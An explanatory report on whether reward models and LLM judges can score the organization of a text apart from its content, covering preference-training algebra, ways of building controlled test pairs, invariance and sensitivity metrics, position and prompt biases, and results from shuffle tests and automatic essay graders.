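# Can reward models judge organization when content is held fixed?

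## What does it mean to judge organization apart from content?

Reward models and LLM judges are language models that score text, including documents and computer programs, most of it written by other language models. A reward model is trained on preference data, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, and it gives any response a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted to grade a response or pick the better of two. This report calls both "judges" where the difference doesn't matter.

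The content of a piece of work is its claims, facts and sentences or, in a program, its behaviour. Its organization is the order of that content, how it is divided into parts, how the parts rank, and how everything looks on the page. A human reader can find every fact in a report correct and still find the report badly organized. It is hard to establish whether a reward model can do the same, because work with good content tends to be well organized too, so a model that responds only to content will appear to respond to both.

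### Two kinds of judge and their uses

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgeStealer* that an LLM judge takes its criteria from the prompt, while a reward model takes them from its training data. A user can therefore ask an LLM judge to ignore the facts and rate only the structure, though it may not succeed. An ordinary reward model has no place for such an instruction, and it usually returns a score without an explanation.

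Developers use the scores to rank systems and to choose among drafts. In best-of-N, a model writes several drafts and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Developers also use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts the model towards whatever scores well. A judge that couldn't detect differences in organization would misorder a leaderboard. It would do more lasting harm in RLHF, because training would not reward the model for organizing its answers.

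A judge can score each response alone (pointwise) or pick the better of two (pairwise). The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise scoring when each candidate needs its own score, and pairwise judging when relative quality matters more. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training with a pairwise LLM judge, which took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise judge. In the pairwise setup, each output's reward was its average win rate against the other outputs in its group.

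The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging probably matters more than usual for organization. A pairwise judge receives both versions of a text, so it can in principle detect that only the arrangement of the sentences differs. A pointwise judge has to give the scrambled version a lower score without having the unscrambled one for comparison.

### What a reward model can learn from pairs

Most reward models learn by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score that the model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The loss is

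$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the first response wins. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

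A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so whatever the responses share cancels out. The model learns whatever features separate preferred responses from rejected ones in its data, and the loss doesn't distinguish the features people cared about from the rest.

As a simplified example, suppose the score is a weighted sum of a content measure $c$ and an organization measure $o$, with weights $w_c$ and $w_o$. The score gap between two responses is then $w_c\,\Delta c + w_o\,\Delta o$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's value minus the loser's.

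- If both responses in every pair are equally well organized, $\Delta o$ is always zero, and training gives no information about $w_o$.
- If the better-organized response always has the better content too, say $\Delta o = k\,\Delta c$, the gap becomes $(w_c + k\,w_o)\,\Delta c$. Any two weights with the same value of $w_c + k\,w_o$ fit the data equally well. One of those solutions has $w_o = 0$.
- If some pairs have the same content and different organization, $\Delta c$ is zero there, and only $w_o$ can lower the loss.

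More data doesn't fix the middle case. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) applies closely related algebra to direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper splits features into core ones, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. A spurious feature gains weight if winners have more of it on average, or if it varies together with a core feature. Both conditions are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so a larger sample from that distribution doesn't remove them. The paper proposes adding ties, which are pairs with the same core features but different spurious ones, where each response counts as the winner half the time. These pairs push the spurious weight towards zero.

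Training a reward model to judge organization calls for pairs with the same content and a definite winner. In *DocReward*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward model on 117,108 pairs of documents that share their text but differ in structure and style. Ordinary preference data contain few such pairs, and those are accidental, but they do contain broad regularities. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if a large share of the better responses are detailed or polite, the model may give more weight to detail or politeness on all prompts, including those where neither is relevant.

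### Four levels of organization

Organization is too broad to test all at once, so it helps to divide it into four levels: the order of units, their grouping into parts, the hierarchy among the parts, and the visual layout. Here is an invented answer to a question about how to remove limescale from a kettle and keep it from coming back. The numbers are only for reference.

> **Removing the scale**
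>
> (1) Limescale is calcium carbonate, which dissolves in weak acid. (2) Therefore equal parts of white vinegar and water will remove it. (3) Boil the mixture, leave it for an hour and rinse the kettle twice.
>
> **Keeping it away**
>
> (4) Hard water leaves new scale each time it boils. (5) A filter jug takes out some of the calcium first. (6) Emptying the kettle overnight helps too, since standing water leaves a deposit as it dries.

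Each damaged version below keeps all six sentences and both headings, word for word.

| Level damaged | New arrangement | Effect on the reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | "Removing the scale": 3, 2, 1. "Keeping it away": 4, 5, 6. | The answer opens with an instruction to boil a mixture that it hasn't introduced. |
| Grouping | "Removing the scale": 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. "Keeping it away": 6. | Most of the advice on prevention sits in the part about removal. |
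| Hierarchy | Sentences and paragraphs as in the original, but "Keeping it away" becomes a subheading inside "Removing the scale". | Prevention looks like a stage of removal. |
| Layout | Everything as in the original, but with headings in small pale type, the first paragraph centred and the second in a narrow column. | The parts are all in place and hard to pick out. |

The levels have a basis in linguistics. *Attention, intentions, and the structure of discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) describes how the utterances in a text naturally group into segments, each with a purpose. Sentences 1 to 3 form one such segment. The border between layout and the other levels comes from *Document Structure* (Power, Scott and Bouayad-Agha, 2003), which distinguishes a document's abstract structure (this is a paragraph, that is a list item) from its appearance (an indent, a blank line, a bullet). The test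 is whether a change can force the writer to reword something. Removing a paragraph break sometimes does, so it changes the abstract structure, whereas replacing indents with blank lines never does.

Programs have the same four levels: the order of functions in a file, the division of code into functions, the way modules contain and call one another, and the layout created by blank lines and indentation. Content here means what the program does when it runs.

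Published work uses "structure" for several of these things. In *DocReward*, it covers margins, white space and page headers as well as the logical organization of the content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for list formatting. A judge could do well on structure in one sense and badly in the other.

### Where content and organization run together

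In its damaged order, the first part of the kettle answer reads "Boil the mixture, leave it for an hour and rinse the kettle twice. Therefore equal parts of white vinegar and water will remove it." Taken literally, this means that the vinegar and water will remove the kettle because someone rinsed it. The words are unchanged, but "it" has lost its intended referent and "therefore" has lost its premise. *Anaphora and Discourse Structure* (Webber, Stone and colleagues, 2003) argues that many connecting adverbials work like pronouns, taking part of their meaning from earlier text. Moving a sentence that contains one can therefore change what the sentence claims.

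Order can change content even without such words. Lascarides (1992), in *Knowledge, Causality and Temporal Representation*, gives the pair "John hit Max. Max turned round." If the sentences are swapped, Max turns round before John hits him. Lascarides and Asher, in *Discourse Relations and Defeasible Knowledge*, explain this by a default rule that readers take the order of telling to be the order of events unless they have information to the contrary. Readers of "Max fell. John pushed him." know that pushes cause falls, so they infer that the push came first. How much a swap changes the content therefore depends partly on what the reader already knows about the events.

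Some bad orderings don't change what a text claims. Lascarides and Asher also describe a man's lovely evening, in which he has a fantastic meal, eats salmon, devours cheese and wins a dancing competition. The last sentence then says that he boned the salmon with great expertise. That sentence is awkward at the end but would be fine next to the mention of the salmon. A reader can still recover what happened, so the fault is almost purely one of organization.

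Changing how text is grouped can also require changing its words. In an example from Power and colleagues, a leaflet describes a cream called Elixir in four short paragraphs. The third introduces an ingredient, aliprosan, and the fourth begins "It should be used only on your lips and face." If an editor merges the paragraphs, "it" appears to mean aliprosan, so the editor has to write "Elixir" instead. Turning a bulleted list of medicines into a single sentence also adds and removes words and changes the punctuation.

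Headings go further, because a heading is itself text. *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing*, a review of psychological research by Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley, reports that headings improve memory for how a text is organized and activate what readers already know, and that titles can bias comprehension towards one topic. A heading in the kettle answer would thus add a small claim about what the paragraph below it is for.

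Organization and content can't be separated entirely. Reordering a text without changing any words sometimes changes its claims, and fixing the pronouns and connectives to preserve those claims changes the wording. When a judge gives a shuffled text a lower score, it may be responding to the disorder or to sentences that have become false or meaningless. Which of the two an experiment measures depends on how its pairs of texts were built.

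### Position bias and prompt wording are separate matters

The order of sentences inside a response is different from the order in which a pairwise judge receives two responses. Position bias is a tendency to favour the response in one position, first or second, and is unrelated to how either response is organized. Swapping the two responses doesn't change which is better, so if a judge prefers a different response after the swap, at least one of its choices is wrong.

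Such changes are common. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles in both orders, using summaries of nearly equal length. When the judges had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. Judges also tend to be less accurate on pairs where they flip. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts agreed with the reference answers on 60–69% of the pairs where the judge was consistent, but only 47–51%, about chance, of those where it flipped.

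Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they find little difference in quality. The evidence is indirect, since the pairs that flipped were barely more similar than the others. If they are right, tests of organization are especially vulnerable to position bias, because two versions of one text are about as similar as candidates can be. A judge that always picks the first slot would score 100% on a test that always puts the well-organized version first, and 50% on one that uses both orders. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, report that an earlier version of their benchmark had this flaw. The right answer was "A" in all of its pairwise comparisons, and a judge could get a perfect score by never choosing "B".

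*JudgeSense* tests how the wording of a judge's instructions affects its judgments. It gave 25 judges the same items under two phrasings of the same request, and repeated each phrasing unchanged to measure how often a judge disagrees with itself. Beyond that noise, rewording reduced agreement by 3 to 6 percentage points on factuality, relevance and preference, and by 18 points on coherence, where judges rate from 1 to 5 how well a summary holds together. A five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a yes or no, but coherence remained the least stable task when *JudgeSense* collapsed the scale to two values. Coherence is the closest of the four to organization, so a small difference between two studies' coherence ratings may come entirely from their prompts.

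### Two opposite failures

A judge can fail by ignoring organization, in which case it would give the original kettle answer and the 3, 2, 1 version the same score, since both contain the same six sentences. It can also fail by rewarding visible signs of organization, such as bullets, bold type and headings, whether or not they help. It would then raise the scrambled version's score if someone added bullets, and might place it above a well-ordered answer in plain paragraphs.

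Many comparisons don't distinguish these judges from each other or from a competent one. A competent judge and a judge that counts headings will both choose a neat answer with headings over a scrambled block of text. On unformatted prose, the judge that counts headings behaves like one that ignores organization, because there are no headings to count. A single judge may also have both faults, ignoring the order of sentences but responding strongly to bullets.

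Rewarding a heading isn't a mistake in itself either, since headings do help readers. In a sample of ordinary preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it, but we can't tell from the choice alone whether they liked the list or what was in it. Swapping the two headings in the kettle answer would be a better test, so that "Keeping it away" stands over the vinegar and "Removing the scale" over the filter jug. The answer would still have all the visible signs of organization, but a judge of organization should mark it down.

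## How is a fair test of organization built and scored?

Swapping the two headings of the kettle answer produces two texts with nearly the same content but different organization. A usable test needs hundreds of such pairs, a check that the content stayed fixed, a reason to call one version in each pair better, and a scoring method that doesn't let a careless judge score well. Researchers make the pairs by reordering the parts by rule, changing the layout of the same text, asking a language model to rewrite it, or refactoring code (restructuring a program without changing its behaviour).

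### Reordering by rule

The easiest method divides a text into units and reorders them, as the shuffle test does with sentences. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) also shuffled blocks of two to five consecutive sentences, which keeps each block readable and disrupts only the order of the blocks. They first shortened every document to 20 sentences, because shuffling moves sentences further in a longer text. The original and shuffled versions automatically match in length, vocabulary and authorship, and a short script can confirm that the content is fixed by sorting each version's sentences alphabetically and comparing the lists.

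Shuffling a text still separates pronouns and connectives from the sentences they depend on, so a judge may notice a stray "therefore" without following the order of the text. In *Inferring Strategies for Sentence Ordering in Multidocument News Summarization*, Barzilay, Elhadad and McKeown (2011) studied how people order sentences. To avoid such clues, they removed connectives and replaced phrases such as "the President" with "President Clinton" before showing anyone the sentences. A test of judges could make the same edits before shuffling, though the original would then read a little stiffly.

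Shuffling also leaves traces that a model can learn. Laban and colleagues therefore recommend testing only models that have never trained on shuffled text. Even then, a model that scores well may not judge ordinary writing well. *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (2022) describes automatic measures that recognized shuffled summaries well but performed close to chance when rating the coherence of real ones.

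### Laying out the text again

For layout, a researcher can extract the text from a finished document and render it in a new design, as Liu and colleagues did to obtain pairs for DocReward. The usual check is to extract the text from both versions and measure the overlap. But conversion can drop captions or repeat page headers, and a column heading that a reader needs may be missing even when the overlap is high.

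Here too, authorship can reveal which version is the original. If people designed all the originals and software produced all the new versions, a judge can do well by recognizing patterns typical of the software. Rendering both versions with the same software would remove that cue, but the test would then include fewer layouts made by people.

### Asking a model to rewrite

A language model can regroup an argument or turn a list into paragraphs, which no simple rule can do, but it also tends to make changes nobody asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text. In one demonstration, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked for versions that began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's reward score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Those two scores alone would suggest that the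 reward model penalizes reviews for starting with a vowel. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which suggests that correcting the typos had raised it.

Their remedy is to compare the first rewrite with the second and leave the original out. Let $\tau$ be the true effect of the attribute on the score and $b$ the bonus that any text gains by passing through GPT-4o. For an original that has the attribute, the differences in score are

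$$\text{original} - \text{first rewrite} = \tau - b, \qquad \text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = (\tau + b) - b = \tau.$$

For the film review, the first comparison gives −2.0 and the second gives 0.

The bonus cancels only if it is the same in both directions and simply adds to the rest of the score. The first condition would probably fail for organization, because a model tends to add headings and linking phrases when it tidies up a text but not when it makes one messier. Reber and colleagues tested length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness, but not organization, so the size of this problem is unknown. They do provide an easy check for unwanted changes. If each rewrite changed only the intended attribute, two rewrites would return the scores to their original distribution, so any shift shows that something else changed.

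Human readers can catch other changes in content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to lengthen scientific sentences without altering their claims, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which are themselves claims. In 67% of the first 46 sentence pairs, most readers thought one version went further beyond the evidence than the other. Three revisions of the prompt didn't stop the padding, but a program that rejected any sentence containing a phrase from a list brought the figure down to 11%.

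### Refactoring code

A researcher can compare two versions of a program by running both on the same tests, but a test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends describing a pass as evidence about the tested behaviour only. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) gives a Java example in which a refactoring moves some lines into a new method. The original program prints "ok", but the new version reads an array element just before it enters the method, and crashes.

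Differential fuzzing is a stricter check, which runs both programs on many generated inputs and compares the results. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) applied it to refactorings by six language models. Even among the stronger models, 19–22% of refactorings behaved differently from the original. If a benchmark included such pairs, a judge could rightly mark down the better-structured program because it's broken, and the benchmark would count that as an error. Fuzzing can't prove that two programs are equivalent either, since it tries only a finite number of inputs.

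A pair also needs a check that the structure changed, because an untouched program passes all its old tests. Refactoring usually alters more than structure. Splitting a long function into five adds four names and several lines, so a judge might prefer the refactored version simply for its descriptive names.

### Looking for leaks

Whatever the method, a researcher can check for leaks by scoring the pairs with rules that don't use the property under test. Chen and colleagues did this for four public sets of paired responses, using small classifiers based only on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The classifiers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the four sets was RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. Its makers tried to prevent judges from winning by choosing the longer response, but choosing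 the shorter one is right on 59.7% of its pairs.

A length rule can't serve as a control on shuffled text because both versions are equally long. A better control would be a rule that uses only the first sentence, since a scrambled text will often open with "It" or "Therefore". If that rule does nearly as well as the judge, the test gives little evidence about whether the judge can assess organization.

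### Who decides which version is better

Most tests assume that the original text is better than the rearranged one. Readers in a study by Laban and colleagues picked the original newspaper article over a shuffled version at least 93% of the time. But whether the assumption holds depends on how much of the text the researcher has moved.

Barzilay and colleagues asked ten people to put ten sets of about nine news sentences each into a readable order. All 100 results seemed acceptable to the researchers, and in eight of the ten sets no two people chose the same order. A text's original order is therefore one of several good ones. But good orders are still rare. When 50 people arranged a single text of eight sentences, they produced 21 different orders out of 40,320 possible ones. If those 21 were the only good orders, a random shuffle would produce one about once in 1,900 tries.

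So the original is probably better organized than a full shuffle of a text that long, but it may not be better than a version with a small change. For example, without the words "first" and "too", the last two sentences of the kettle answer would read equally well in either order. In Barzilay and colleagues' data, sentences on the same topic stayed close together, but their order varied. Splitting up a topic is therefore more likely to make a text worse than reordering the sentences within it.

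The original can also be the worse version. The same researchers took ten machine-made summaries that assessors had marked down for poor ordering and rearranged the sentences by hand. Readers found five of the rearranged versions fully comprehensible, but only one of the originals. The experiment had just two readers and a p-value of 0.07, but the same could easily happen with answers written by language models, whose first arrangement isn't necessarily the best. In interviews, the readers tended to blame the choice of content when poor ordering made a summary hard to follow. People asked only which text is better may therefore pick the better-ordered one but think they prefer its content.

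A test can also ask people about each pair, with a question specific to the property, instead of assuming the original is better. In Chen and colleagues' study, three annotators compared the two versions without knowing which one a model had edited. An edit entered the test only if the majority answer matched its intended effect, and the researchers dropped a whole type of edit if annotators agreed on it less than 75% of the time. This left 342 of the 478 pairs. In an earlier version of the procedure, a language model made this decision. It rejected all 12 edits of one kind, with notes that described the change but dismissed it as unimportant. Filtering the test this way would leave out the changes that judges miss.

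### Scoring with two numbers

Suppose a researcher has 100 well-ordered texts. Each comes with a faithful paraphrase in the same order and a scrambled version that readers agree is worse. A judge reads each version separately and answers "well organized" or "badly organized". The verdict should stay the same for the paraphrase, which is a control edit, and change for the scrambled version.

Chen and colleagues define invariance, $S$, and sensitivity, $R$, for a judge $J$, a text $x$ and an edited text $Tx$:

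$$S = \Pr\big[J(x) = J(Tx)\big] \text{ over control edits}, \qquad R = \Pr\big[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big] \text{ over real changes}.$$

Here are three invented judges.

| Judge | Same verdict on the paraphrase | Changed verdict on the scrambled text | $S$ | $R$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the texts, often misses disorder | 92 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Constant: always "well organized" | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
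| Erratic: tosses a coin every time | about 50 of 100 | about 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The constant judge has the best invariance and the coin has the best sensitivity, but neither uses the text. Only the first judge changes its verdict more often after scrambling (35%) than after paraphrasing (8%).

Chen and colleagues prove that neither number limits the other. For any values $s$ and $r$ between 0 and 1, consider a judge that stores its verdict on the original, repeats it with probability $s$ after a control edit, and reverses it with probability $r$ after a real change. No edit belongs to both groups, so the two probabilities can take any values independently. Such a judge would have to identify the kind of edit, so the proof doesn't describe real judges. But it shows that we can't learn from research on making verdicts stable alone whether judges respond to the changes they should.

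The paper's further claim that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one seems too strong, because $S + R - 1$ is zero for the constant judge and the coin, and 0.27 for the judge that reads. But a single number doesn't show the type of fault. Judges with $(S, R)$ of (0.95, 0.30) and (0.50, 0.75) both get 0.25, yet the first misses most disorder and the second changes its verdict on about half the paraphrases.

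When the verdict is a score, $R$ counts changes in either direction, so a judge that gave scrambled texts *higher* scores would count as sensitive. A test of organization should therefore also report how many of the changes were in the right direction.

### Comparing judges at the same invariance

Suppose the first judge gives scores from 0 to 10, and the researcher counts a verdict as changed when the score moves by at least 2 points. With a margin of 1 point, more verdicts would count as changed after both kinds of edit, and the judge's results might go from (0.92, 0.35) to (0.70, 0.62) even though the judge had not improved.

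A second judge might have an $S$ of 0.74 and a sensitivity of 0.48 at a margin of 1 point, and 0.93 and 0.20 at a margin of 2. If one lab tested the first judge with the wide margin and another tested the second with the narrow one, the second would look more sensitive, at 0.48 against 0.35. When both have an $S$ of at least 0.90, the first is more sensitive, at 0.35 against 0.20. Chen and colleagues therefore ask every judge for a graded verdict, apply the margin themselves, and compare sensitivity only where $S$ is at least 0.90.

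The paper tested seven LLM judges this way in four domains, using different model families to write the edits, check them and judge them. On average, invariance ($S$) was 0.945 and sensitivity ($R$) was 0.319, so the judges were steady under control edits but missed about two-thirds of the real changes. Two judges had the same invariance, 0.906, but sensitivities of 0.447 and 0.245, so a test of invariance alone would have rated them equal. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.561. All seven are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. The abstract also reports an effect of prompting models for accuracy, but according to the results section, nobody has measured that effect yet. The figures for $S$ and $R$ don't depend on it.

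This study tested overclaiming, not organization. The real changes made a scientific claim broader or more confident than its evidence allowed, for instance by changing "may help in one river basin" to "helps in all basins." The result makes it plausible that judges with stable verdicts could miss disorder too, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### Damage under one criterion, control under another

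Chen and colleagues counted changes in clause order among the edits that should not affect a judge's verdict. That was right for their question, since reordering clauses doesn't make a claim stronger. Judges changed their verdicts 8.4% of the time on the 22 usable items of this kind, compared with 5.3% when the style was made more formal and 2.9% when formatting was added or removed. The study counts all of these changed verdicts as errors.

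A test of organization could reverse these roles, with reordering as the damaging edit and deleting "may" from a claim as the control, because that deletion leaves the arrangement unchanged. Whether an edit should matter depends on the criterion as well as the edit, so a value of $S$ published for one criterion can't simply be applied to another. A judge may even have a high $S$ on overclaiming partly because it ignores order.

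Paraphrases aren't a sufficient control for organization either. A judge that penalized any change to the original order would score perfectly in the example above, with $S = 1$ and $R = 1$, even if it couldn't distinguish a good reordering from a bad one. A second control, a different order that readers consider equally good, would reveal this flaw. Barzilay and colleagues' ten orders for each set of sentences are the kind of material this control needs.

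### Noise from the prompt

Both numbers rest on the assumption that the verdict would have stayed the same if nothing had changed. Yet in *JudgeSense*, rewording the request lowered agreement on coherence ratings by 18 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues traced most of that loss to the five-point scale. When they merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss shrank by about 59%, to 7.4 points, which is still about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. A different cutoff would give a somewhat different figure.

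Even the smaller figure would disturb the worked example. Suppose a laboratory scores the originals with one prompt and the edited versions with a reworded one, and the rewording reverses a random fraction $q$ of the two-way verdicts. The measured values become

$$S' = S(1-q) + (1-S)\,q, \qquad R' = R(1-q) + (1-R)\,q.$$

With $q = 0.074$, the scores of the judge that reads the texts change from (0.92, 0.35) to (0.86, 0.37). Its sensitivity seems to have gone up because some verdicts changed by accident. Using exactly the same prompt for both versions of a text avoids this error, and repeating the test with several phrasings of the prompt shows how much the result depends on the wording.

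Judges also sometimes give different ratings when the same prompt is repeated, which can make them look insensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, one DeepSeek model's consistency on coherence fell only 0.2 points when the prompt changed, but its consistency was already low: it gave the same rating to an identical prompt just 63% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B always gave the same rating to an identical prompt, and its consistency fell 33 points when the prompt changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret any result where repeat agreement is below 90%. A test of organization could also measure repeat agreement by including a third kind of pair, in which the two texts are identical.

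How often a model repeats its own ratings can vary with the test setup. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence ratings 99.8% of the time when the researchers called it directly, but 68% of the time when they ran it through an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. In Chen and colleagues' study, which used a different grading scale, the same model repeated its grade on only 41% of items, although it was also the most sensitive judge they tested.

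An earlier version of *JudgeSense* concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. That conclusion rested on three judges from one company, and the current version withdraws it. Across the judges with interpretable results, the loss on coherence ranged from 6 to 33 points, a spread comparable to the differences between tasks. A finding about organization from one or two judges may therefore reflect those judges more than judges in general.

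Two-way verdicts are stable, but Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that they don't show when a judge moves from a confident "yes" to a hesitant one. They would also hide a mild dislike of scrambled text, which the test would record as no sensitivity to organization.

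## Do judges notice when sentences or paragraphs are out of order?

Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced the shuffle test in 2008, before there were LLM judges, and Laban and colleagues trace its history from there. Barzilay and Lapata's program turned each text into a grid with a row for every sentence and a column for every entity, such as a person or a company, and marked which sentences mention which entities. In a well-ordered article, mentions of one entity tend to cluster in neighbouring rows, and shuffling spreads them out. A classifier trained on these grids learned to tell originals from shuffled copies.

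Later researchers added more linguistic features and then neural networks, and accuracy on *Wall Street Journal* articles rose to 93%. All of these systems had trained on shuffled articles. Laban and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a larger general-purpose model, on the same task in about ten minutes and reached 97.8%. They didn't count this as progress because the model had most likely learned to detect traces of shuffling.

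### What language models find surprising

Laban and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI that had never trained on the task. It assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. The surprisal of a word $w_i$ is

$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10. The researchers added this up over each version of a text and counted the version with the higher total as the shuffled one. Nobody asked the model which version was better.

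The medium-sized GPT-2 identified the shuffled version 94.5% of the time, averaged over newspaper articles, legislation and Reddit posts. When the researchers moved blocks of five sentences instead of single sentences, the average fell to 77.9%. Accuracy fell only slightly on legislation, from 98.7% to 94.5%, but on Reddit posts it fell from 89.5% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On newspaper articles, GPT-2 got 85.3% right with blocks of five, compared with 94% for human readers.

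A text of 20 sentences has 19 joins between neighbouring sentences, and a full shuffle breaks nearly all of them. Shuffling the text in blocks of five sentences breaks at most three. If each broken join makes the next few words harder to predict, GPT-2 can do well on the ordinary test by detecting bad joins, whether or not it tracks how the whole article develops. This matters for judging reports because a badly organized report is usually more like the block version, with paragraphs that read well but come in the wrong order.

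Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, measured how shuffling sentences changed surprisal in a small version of GPT-2. Shuffling whole texts raised the average surprisal in 86% of five-sentence stories and 96% of dialogues. When they shuffled only the sentences before the last one, the surprisal of the last sentence rose in 72% of the dialogues but only 50% of the stories, the rate expected by chance.

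Part of that 50% comes from a flaw in the test. When Beyer and colleagues looked through the data by hand, they found that the last sentence could sometimes follow naturally from the shuffled context. In one story, the narrator goes dancing with friends, dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe, and the next weekend is asked to stay home. The shuffled version mentions the broken toe before it explains that the friends love to dance, but the ending still makes sense because the reader already knows about the toe.

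If GPT-2, a small model from 2019, makes predictions that depend on sentence order, the much larger models behind today's LLM judges very probably do too. But GPT-2 isn't a judge and surprisal doesn't measure quality, so the judges' scores could still be unaffected by order.

### Essay graders

Testing companies and some US states use automatic graders to mark exam essays. These graders train on essays scored by humans and give each new essay a numerical score. They resemble pointwise reward models, except that reward models train on preferences.

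*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) tested three automatic graders on school essays with shuffled sentences, using about 100 essays for each of eight exam questions. Shuffling changed the scores by 10% for SkipFlow, a neural network designed to capture coherence, by 2% for a grader that compares each essay with stored examples of every grade, and by 3% for a grader that uses the language model BERT. Almost half of the essays whose scores changed got a higher score. Two experts with more than five years in language testing compared samples of edited essays with the originals, and both said that shuffling should lower the score.

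SkipFlow's 10% may come from scoring only the start of each essay, rather than from sensitivity to order. When Singla and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to an essay's score, words after roughly the first 30% of the essay contributed nothing to SkipFlow's score. Shuffling would then change the score by changing which sentences came first, and the score would rise about as often as it fell. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both findings.

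Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, applied the same method to SkipFlow and the grader with stored examples. On average, 31% of an essay's words were enough to reproduce SkipFlow's score to within one point, while the other grader needed about half. Changing the order of the most important words had little effect on either grader's scores.

The training data may explain this. If pupils with better ideas also order them better, a grader can match the human scores without giving order any weight, just as a reward model can.

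*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested five graders on essays with shuffled sentences, bad grammar or clumsy synonyms. Across these edits combined, three of the graders raised the scores of more than half the essays. A neural grader called LSTM-MoT instead lowered the scores of 89% of essays, by an average of 23% of the scoring range. It also lowered the scores of about 91% of essays after the researchers added material and about 91% after they deleted some. The study had no control edits, so LSTM-MoT may have lowered scores after any edit, whether or not the edit made the essay worse.

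In the same study, 200 people scored edited essays. For shuffled essays, 68.6% gave a lower score than the original's and 14.5% gave a higher one, with an average drop of 24.2%. For essays with bad grammar, 91.3% gave a lower score, and the average drop was 39.5%, about 1.6 times as large. These figures are rough because the survey concentrated on edits that the graders had handled badly, and some participants saw the original's score before giving their own. They still suggest that people score disordered essays lower, and ungrammatical ones lower still.

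### Asking an LLM judge to rate coherence

Unlike essay graders, LLM judges can take instructions, so a user can ask them to rate how well sentences fit together. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, asked this of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Prometheus, an open model trained to grade text. They damaged each of 1,000 short texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables) in 18 ways. One edit swapped sentences by rule, without changing any words.

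The judges rated each version separately on a scale of 1 to 5, for 11 criteria including coherence, grammaticality and overall quality. In the main experiment, the definition of coherence covered conjunctions and the causal and temporal links between sentences. For each rating, the researchers sampled ten responses, in which the judge wrote a short analysis before giving a score. GPT-3.5 gave the undamaged texts close to 5 on every criterion, so scores had plenty of room to fall. The table shows the average drop in points after each edit. GPT-4's figures come from a fifth of the texts.

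| Edit | GPT-3.5, coherence | GPT-3.5, overall quality | GPT-4, overall quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences swapped | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Wrong connectives | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Wrong verb forms | 0.98 | 1.30 | 2.20 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.16 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| Words swapped within sentences | 1.74 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.91 | 3.09 | 3.54 |

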